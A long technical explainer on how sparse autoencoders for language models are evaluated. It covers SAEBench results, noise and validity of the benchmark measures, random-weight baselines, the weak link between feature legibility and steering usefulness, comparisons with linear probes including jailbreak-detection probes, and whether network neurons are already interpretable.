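These results do not transfer directly to SAEs. Each repeat trained a new model on different data, so a ranking could change because the model had changed, as in the impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues. In addition, predictive accuracy measures how well a model fits the world, not how faithfully an explanation describes the model. Still, Gan and colleagues advise testing stability on the data at hand instead of inferring it from good performance elsewhere, and that advice suits SAEs too.

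## Does any one sparse autoencoder win on every test?

Most papers that introduce a new SAE design test it mainly on sparsity and reconstruction, so they can't show whether it is better at anything else. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built *SAEBench* to find out. They trained over 200 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures. The SAEs cover seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

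| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's predictive performance survives with the SAE in place |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's description to pick out the passages where it is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one feature, or a handful, detects a known concept such as the language of a text |
| Absorption | How often a feature for a word's first letter misses words because other features have taken over its job |
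| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact (Paris is in Japan) and leave related facts alone (people there speak French) |
| Unlearning | Whether turning down biology features removes dangerous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether a classifier that confuses profession with gender improves when researchers delete the gender features |
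| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one class, such as dentists, harms only the classifier for that class |

The measures compare SAEs with one another. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of these tasks, so the best SAE on a measure may still be a poor choice for the task.

### How Matryoshka SAEs work

Six of the designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change what the features have to do. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted large dictionaries that keep their general features instead of splitting or absorbing them. Their SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first m₁ features must rebuild the activation x without help from the rest, and so must the first m₂, and so on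 up to the full dictionary. If x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ features, the main part of the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖².

In Dorrell's example, "dog" is (1, 0), a labrador's activation is (1, 1), and an ordinary SAE leaves "dog" inactive on labradors. If "dog" is in a small inner dictionary and the labrador feature is only in the full one, the inner dictionary rebuilds a labrador as (0, 0) when "dog" is inactive, with a squared error of 2, and as (1, 0) when "dog" is active, with an error of 1. The full dictionary can be exact either way, so the nested loss is lower when "dog" is active on all dogs, including labradors.

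It does not favour a perfectly clean one, though. The inner dictionary has too few features, so mixing them reduces its error, as in an SAE whose L0 is too low. If "dog" tilts to (1, 0.1), the inner error on a labrador falls from 1 to 0.80, while the error on any other dog rises by only 0.01 in each dictionary. The tilt lowers the total loss if more than about a tenth of the dogs are labradors. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

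### Which SAEs lead on which measures

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs preserved Gemma-2-2B's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well, but P-anneal and ReLU still did worse.

The ranking was quite different on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs came only fifth of seven on reconstruction, but at an L0 between 40 and 200 they led on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, with a margin of 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Above an L0 of 200 they often lost the lead, and their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Their lead on sparse probing is less certain than their other leads, because an earlier post on the design, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, reports mixed results there. ReLU SAEs did poorly on most measures, but the 65,000-feature versions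 with an L0 above 200 had the best single-feature probing scores.

Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. They also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and lowered SCR scores for most other designs. Splitting is a likely reason for the lower SCR scores. If a larger dictionary spreads "gender" over more features, deleting the top 20 leaves more of it behind.

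The best L0 also depended on the measure. Fewer active features often helped legibility. More active features reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, while sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked in between. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but found no value that was best for every task. They also chose not to combine the measures into one score, because users want different things, the measures differ in scale and noise, and any weights would be arbitrary and could hide the trade-offs.

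Two public SAEs show what this looks like in practice. Both belong to Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs, and both describe layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored each of them five times, with these averages:

| Measure | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 |
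| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| SCR, ten features deleted | 0.287 | 0.174 |

The larger SAE does better on the first two measures and the smaller one does better on the other two, so if these were the only SAEs available, both would be on the Pareto front.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

Chanin, a co-author of the benchmark, collected these scores for an audit of six of its measures. The audit leaves out absorption, which tests for one particular fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models. It includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

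The simplest check was to score the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds. Let s be the standard deviation of the repeated scores. If someone scores two SAEs once each, Chanin calculates that the difference is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s.

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and the 2.78 accounts for estimating s from only five repeats. For the larger Gemma Scope SAE, the threshold is 0.004 for sae-probes with one feature, 0.016 for automated interpretability, 0.031 for SCR with ten features deleted and 0.035 for the original sparse probing. For TPP with ten features deleted, the threshold is about 0.039, above the SAE's average score of 0.025, so a single TPP comparison at that setting is mostly noise.

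A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and checked whether the SAEs with higher scores had directions closer to the true ones. A rank correlation of 1 means that ranking the SAEs by score and by closeness gives the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite. For sparse probing with 16 features, the correlation was 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. For TPP with ten features deleted, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten features deleted but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse with 500 deleted. Even with ten deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin had built from the correct features.

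The remaining check followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens, since a good measure should rise as an SAE learns. TPP and SCR both fell during training when 500 features were deleted, and SCR also fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs when ten were deleted. *SAEBench* had already given some reason to doubt TPP, because SAEs for a network with random weights scored higher on it than SAEs for the trained network. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the weaker classifiers a random network produces.

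Chanin recommends dropping both measures. The case against TPP is strong, but the case against SCR is more mixed, because the main SAEBench results delete 20 features, and at that setting SCR still correlated positively with the truth on the main artificial dataset. Relying on SCR would still be unwise, because with ten features deleted, its correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of that dataset, though each variant had only five trained SAEs.

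The other measures can separate very different SAEs but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Seven of 34 scores clearly separated the versions. Four were basic statistics such as reconstruction error, and the other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one feature, and sae-probes with five. The average correlation between rankings by different measures was 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs and 0.08 for these similar ones.

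Sae-probes is the most reliable measure apart from reconstruction, but it can't detect when features have the wrong decoder directions. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature wrote some other feature's direction. This ruins the SAE as a description of the network. But both kinds of sparse probing and automated interpretability gave almost exactly the same scores as before, because they depend only on when a feature is active. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. SCR and TPP, the two measures that Chanin rejects, therefore detect a serious fault that sae-probes misses.

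### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether an SAE could score well without learning much. They trained three kinds of SAE, each with one part kept at or near its random starting values. The first had a frozen decoder, so its feature directions were random. The second had a frozen encoder, so random weights largely determined when its features were active. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

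The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

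Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. This conclusion is a little generous to the baselines, because the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither does well on both probing and RAVEL. The trained SAE also has a clear lead when probes can use five features.

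In addition, the soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f a real feature of the network, perpendicular to r. The direction

0.8 r + 0.6 f

has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so it is allowed, and its similarity to f is 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore still point each direction a long way towards a real feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the greatest possible similarity to f fell to 0.31. Variance explained dropped to 0.691, but single-feature probing only to 0.637 and RAVEL to 0.681. So these two measures do give a lot of credit to SAEs that have learned rather little.

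Across several layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Training helps, but a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. RAVEL scores also depend heavily on the layer. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

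Another experiment used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and some rare. All the SAEs had the correct dictionary size and L0. Each explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones. TopK recovered 43%. On other artificial data, which included hierarchies of concepts, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four designs.

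That is almost the reverse of the SAEBench ranking, and it is hard to say which to believe. The artificial data has known answers but may not resemble a language model's activations. On real activations, TopK had no special advantage over its own frozen baselines.

### Are the most active features the worst ones?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that benchmarks collect measures without first stating what the features are for. They propose that features should form a basis of "atomic interpretable units", a set of basic parts that people can use to explain what a model does. This gives five requirements. Each feature should stand for one concept, no two features should duplicate each other, the features should cover all the concepts, every feature should be used, and only a few should be active on any one input.

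Most of this is familiar, but the framework exposes a problem with averages. The usual scores count every feature equally, even though some features do far more of the work. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of feature i on an input as its share of the total feature strength:

dominance of i = |hᵢ| / (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₘ|).

If three features are active with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The SAEs had thousands of features, but the ten most frequently active supplied 7.8% of the total strength in the median SAE and over 30% in some.

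Zhang and Wang then tested legibility separately for features with high and low average dominance, using over 600 SAEs. A language model reads a feature's description and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Only the exact order counts as correct, so guessing would score about 17%. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and persisted when the researchers changed the language models or compared features that were active equally often.

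The gap matters more when comparing some designs. Among the least dominant quarter of features, BatchTopK SAEs scored 69.9% and ReLU SAEs 62.1%. Among the most dominant quarter, the scores were 61.5% and 60.5%. BatchTopK would look more legible on an ordinary average, though most of its advantage is in features that contribute little. L0 also varied among these SAEs, so the design may not be the only cause.

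Dominant features also had more near-duplicates. The most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per feature as the average, where two features count as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Some of these pairs are hard to notice because they are active in different places. In one TopK SAE, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but adding either direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same next word on most test prompts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Someone reading the two features' descriptions would miss that they have much the same effect.

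### Which differences hold up?

Noise can make trade-offs appear where there are none. Suppose that two SAEs are equally good and that each gets eight independent, noisy scores. One will seem to dominate only if it wins all eight comparisons, which has a probability of

2 × (½)⁸ ≈ 0.8%.

In the other 99% of cases, each SAE wins at least once, so both are on the front. Real measures are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but adding noisy measures to a benchmark still tends to put more SAEs on the front. For example, the soft-frozen SAE is on the front in the table above only because its RAVEL score is 0.008 higher than the trained SAE's, which is much less than the standard deviation between seeds (about 0.04).

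The result also depends on the choice of measures. If we drop SCR from the Gemma Scope comparison and replace the original sparse probing with sae-probes, the two SAEs tie at 0.763 on single-feature probing, and the larger one dominates. If we allow five features per concept, the smaller SAE leads by 0.806 to 0.800, so a very small trade-off returns.

Differences in reconstruction are the most secure, because reconstruction error separated SAEs far more clearly than any other measure in Chanin's audit. ReLU SAEs reconstruct worse than most newer designs at the same L0, and Matryoshka SAEs sacrifice some reconstruction accuracy. The gains from Matryoshka SAEs are less certain. Their lead on TPP should count for little and their lead on SCR is doubtful, but RAVEL is fairly repeatable at the layer *SAEBench* used. Their advantage on absorption is large and is what the nested loss should produce,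 although Chanin did not audit that measure. At least among current designs, there is probably a real trade-off between accurate reconstruction and low absorption.

The conflict over dictionary size also does not depend on SCR or TPP, since larger dictionaries reconstruct better but show more feature absorption. TPP's higher scores at high L0 may mean nothing, but results on RAVEL and absorption also improve with more active features, so the tension with short descriptions remains. Most apparent trade-offs between close variants of a single design could easily be noise, and researchers would need to train each variant with several seeds to show otherwise.

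## Are the most legible parts also the most useful ones?

People who steer a model with an SAE often choose a feature by reading the descriptions. They assume that a feature they can understand will also change the model's behaviour as its description suggests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this assumption on 90 SAEs with 16,384 features each. They trained five designs at six levels of sparsity, with L0 from about 50 to 820, on a middle layer of each of three language models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B.

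### Scoring legibility and steering

Their legibility measure is the *SAEBench* version of the automated interpretability score. Each feature's description is based on 15 short passages in which the feature is active. It is then tested on 14 new passages, four in which the feature is active and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of these 14 that a language model classifies correctly using the description, and an SAE's legibility is the average score over 100 of its features. Random passages seldom activate a sparse feature, so always answering "none" would score about 10 out of 14, or 0.71, and a score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that.

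The steering test uses the same 100 features. For each one, the researchers add its direction at six different strengths while the model answers an instruction. They choose the best strength on five instructions and score the feature on five others. The steering score, taken from AxBench, is the harmonic mean of ratings from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency. A fluent, relevant reply that includes the concept awkwardly is rated 1 for concept and 2 for the others, so it scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. The average scores were between 0.13 and 0.17 on the three models. If every successful reply scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, about one reply in ten would be successful, so a typical SAE feature hardly steers the model.

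### Do the two rankings agree?

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. We take every possible pair of SAEs and check whether the more legible one is also better at steering. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with four SAEs:

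| SAE | Legibility | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.10 |

A is more legible than B and C but steers worse than either, so the legibility and steering rankings order those two pairs differently. They order the other four pairs the same way, which gives τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

The real result was close to this. Across all 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a τ of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we picked two of the SAEs at random, the more legible one would be better at steering about 65% of the time. The agreement depended heavily on sparsity, as the middle column shows. (The last column repeats the analysis after a selection step described below.)

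| L0 | τ, all 100 features | τ, selected features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

There are only 15 SAEs at each L0, and of these six correlations, only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero. At an L0 of 520, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.16. This is reasonable evidence that the link weakens as more features are active, but not that it reverses.

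Sparsity may also explain part of the overall figure. The sparser SAEs were generally more legible, and if they also steered better, pooling all the sparsity levels would produce a positive τ even if legibility made no difference by itself. Among SAEs with the same L0, the average τ was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Both scores also depend on the feature's automatic description, which is the concept the judge looks for in a steered reply. A bad description lowers both scores, which would increase their agreement.

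### Choosing features by their effects

Wang and colleagues suspected that the many features that barely steer the model were distorting the comparison, so they looked for a way to select the ones that steer it well. They amplify one feature at a time and record the change in −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to its most likely next token. For example, if amplifying a feature raises p from 0.4 to 0.8, the change is −log 2, or about −0.69. They rank features by the size of the change in either direction, test groups of them, and keep the group that steers best for each SAE.

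This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The paper reports this as a 52.52% improvement over the best earlier selection rule. That number seems to be the average difference, in percentage points, between the two rules' percentage gains over no selection. The new scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the earlier rule's.

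After selection, the overall τ fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the features that steer best, legibility is at best irrelevant and may be harmful. The data don't readily support that conclusion, because they compare the steering of an SAE's selected features with the average legibility of its 100 sampled features, rather than with the legibility of the selected features themselves. An SAE could have a poor average while its best steering features were perfectly readable. The 2025 version of the paper reported a τ of −0.07, but its interval also included zero, and it compared legibility with the percentage gain from selection, which tends to favour SAEs with low initial scores.

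There would be a trade-off only if the best available SAEs had to lose some legibility to steer better, and a weak correlation doesn't show that. Even if the two rankings were completely unrelated, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of the 90 SAEs was in the top ten on both. The experiment does show that a legibility score is a poor substitute for a steering test. But it covers only one use, and an auditor may care more about noticing a problem than about steering the model.

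A strong link between legibility and usefulness for steering would have been a little surprising, because steering depends on the decoder's directions, and the legibility score hardly changed when Chanin shuffled them.

### Activity does not determine effect

Researchers also choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, using correlations, statistical tests or the weights of a probe. Like legibility scores, these measures can favour features that are not useful for changing the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the hypothetical example of an activation in which two numbers are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first alone has no effect on it. More ordinary text would not reveal which number matters, because the two never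 differ on such text.

They prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction along which the observed activations never vary, those observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Someone with access to the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple sums. When deleting a single feature changed the answer's probability, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and a probe did so in 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token, where many of the features were never active. For those features it predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

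In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed this. Deleting the feature in 23rd place raised it to 0.403. (They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.)

Gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, but for most features their predictions were very inaccurate at five times the feature's highest observed activity. Anyone who plans to use large steering steps should test the actual intervention, as Wang and colleagues did.

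### How reliable is a legibility score?

Random noise in the legibility scores would weaken their correlation with steering, even if the underlying link were strong. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much noise there is. They scored about 250 features from each of two language models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated

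reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation between repeats).

A reliability of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and 0 means the differences between features' scores are indistinguishable from noise. Of the four legibility measures tested, the table shows detection, which was the steadiest and is also the most similar to the measure in the steering experiment.

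| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Using a different random draw from the same text changed the ranking of the features almost completely. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random selections would. Simulation, the older measure that correlates predicted and actual activity, had a reliability of about zero across draws.

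Low agreement between scores from different text sources is less worrying, since a feature may really be clearer in an encyclopedia than in computer code. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

Averages over many features are much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. The steering experiment averages over 100 features per SAE, so the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/100), or about 0.14 standard deviations. The largest difference that van der Ben and colleagues found between SAE designs on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, which is large enough to detect with 100 features. The same two designs differed by only 0.10 on another measure, which is too small to detect. Noise could therefore account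 for some of the weak correlation with steering, especially among SAEs with the same L0. Noise is a more serious problem for someone who uses the scores to choose individual features.

A clear feature can also get a low score because its written description is bad. For this reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* develops measures that don't use a description, and compares them with human judgements.

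### Legible features that miss cases

Even a reliable score could fail to show what a feature misses. If a feature's description is "harmful requests", we would like it to be active on all harmful requests, but we can't learn which ones it misses from the passages that activate it. The *SAEBench* score rarely detects these misses either, because its ten random passages will seldom contain a harmful request. A feature that misses half of all harmful requests could still get a perfect score.

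In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether legible features reliably activate on similar text. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, they found 1,347 features with a legibility score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between legibility and sensitivity was only 0.24.

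To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, people compared some that had failed to activate a feature with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

The six per cent figure may be too low for the dictionary as a whole, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out about four fifths of the features they sampled, which either were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. Since larger dictionaries get higher automated interpretability scores, a researcher who chose the dictionary size by legibility alone would tend to get features that miss more cases.

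### Human judgements

Most of this evidence relies on language models as readers. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) instead used human participants to compare single neurons with the parts found by a dictionary method. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 met the inclusion criteria. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate one part and nine that do not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time.

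On ResNet50, an image network, people were right 83.5% of the time for dictionary parts and 78.8% for neurons. In some trials, people could answer correctly without noticing any finer pattern, for instance by picking the animal when none of the contrasting images showed one. When the researchers chose contrasting images from similar categories, the gap widened, with people right 85.1% of the time for dictionary parts and 76.2% for neurons. On a second network, VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%.

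They also estimated how much each part mattered to the network's decisions. The dictionary parts mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. So the dictionary parts were more legible without mattering less to the network, which is evidence against a trade-off here. However, the study used image networks and non-negative matrix factorization, an older dictionary method, so we can't assume that SAEs for language models would give the same result. The importance estimates also came from gradients and did not test whether the parts were useful in practice.

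### Comparisons with plain probes

Even the best SAE can do worse than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy, and compared classifiers that read a model's SAE features with ordinary ones, such as logistic regression, that read its activations directly. The SAE classifiers did worse on average. They also did worse when there was little training data, when one answer was much rarer than the other, and when some of the labels were wrong, conditions where a small set of meaningful features might have helped.

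The SAE classifiers won on some individual datasets, so the researchers also tried combining methods, but combinations that included SAEs did not consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods. In a post about the work, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction loss may not be a great guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful requests even when they are disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They hoped that a probe using only a few SAE features would detect the concept itself rather than accidental patterns in the training data.

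Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which uses every number in the activation, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

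The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these generalised worse than probes on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information, so the limit of 20 features was not the only problem. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority, and the team later moved towards what Nanda (2025) calls pragmatic interpretability.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows about SAEs. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, said that even a perfect SAE might not have helped. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that they might not, however good the concepts are. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones the probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable,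 but that such a large one suggested the SAE had not found the right concept.

Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the datasets. A faithful SAE would then find the model's version and score lower for it, while a linear probe would learn the datasets' version. This is a weakness of such tests as measures of faithfulness, but someone who needs to catch harmful requests will still prefer the linear probe.

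### Discovering unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) accepts the negative results but argues that they concern only tasks where the researcher starts with a known concept, such as harmful intent, and wants to detect it (probing) or add it to the output (steering). Good methods for these tasks already exist. In AxBench, for example, prompting the model to include the concept worked better than steering with SAE features. It is much harder to use a probe to find out which concepts matter when nobody has a list of them, and an SAE provides such a list.

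In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the features that best predicted how many readers clicked, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. In another example, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this.

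Legibility matters more for generating hypotheses than for steering or probing. A linear probe can work well even if nobody can describe its direction, but researchers can't test a hypothesis that they can't put into words. Unreliable features are also less of a problem, because once researchers have drawn a hypothesis from a feature, they can label the headlines directly and check it without the SAE.

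The distinction mostly fits the published results. Finding accidental patterns in a dataset is a discovery task, and Smith and colleagues found SAEs helpful for it. They used SAE features to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, then removed those differences. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on such tasks with simpler methods, so researchers should compare SAEs with strong baselines for discovery too.

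People also disagree about how much discovery is worth. Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. For example, they could correct a classifier that confuses profession with gender, even without gender labels, by reading the SAE features and deleting the ones about gender. One reply was that collecting the missing data would usually take a similar amount of effort.

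The larger difficulty for an auditor is that testing hypotheses weeds out false ones but doesn't reveal those that were missed. Finding half of the concepts that predict clicks is still useful to a researcher, but an auditor who finds only half of a model's hidden behaviours may have missed the dangerous one.

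## Are the network's own neurons already the right parts?

An auditor who reads a network's own neurons does not have to train a dictionary first. The usual objection is that neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, which most researchers explain by superposition. Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the best-known mixtures, rejected that explanation in October 2026. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the AI company Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread the early examples and that most neurons in modern models are legible.

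### What reading neurons would save

The neurons in question are the units in the middle of an MLP sublayer. In many current language models, each one computes two dot products with the incoming activation x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are the neuron's weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds a fixed direction d to the model's main activation, in proportion to a. The output of the whole sublayer is

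a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

An SAE's decoder computes a sum of the same form, but the sum over neurons is the network's own calculation, so it has no reconstruction error. Everyone who examines the same network also finds the same neurons, whereas SAEs trained with different random seeds can learn different features. If people could understand the neurons, they could avoid both of these problems with dictionaries.

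The activation a can be negative. If g · x is 2, SiLU gives 1.76, so the neuron's activation is 5.28 when u · x is 3 and −5.28 when u · x is −3. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and interprets each one separately.

The sum describes only the MLP sublayers, so attention needs its own decomposition. It is also exact only if the reader keeps every neuron, and a model may have thousands in each layer.

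### Were the early examples misread?

The most famous mixed neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to *推翻一切！*, a summary by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone, 2026), fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat also activate it, while round shapes push its activation in the negative direction.

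Another well-known example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a spare combination of neurons, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later layer uses that combination. The supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, which is relevant to both cars and dogs. They looked like dog neurons because researchers had generated the image that activated each neuron most, and the training data contained far more dogs than cars.

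InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata blames the network's architecture. In a network with newer design features but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible.

He also tried to force superposition by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. The ten neurons stayed legible but covered broader categories. One replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. The result is not decisive, because curves are in nearly every photograph, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were rarely present. When features were common, those networks dropped the less important ones. For a language model, the more important case is a large number of rare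 facts competing for the same neurons.

### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to several things. Cammarata's explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one meaning during training, then extends it to related ones, and then extends those in turn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

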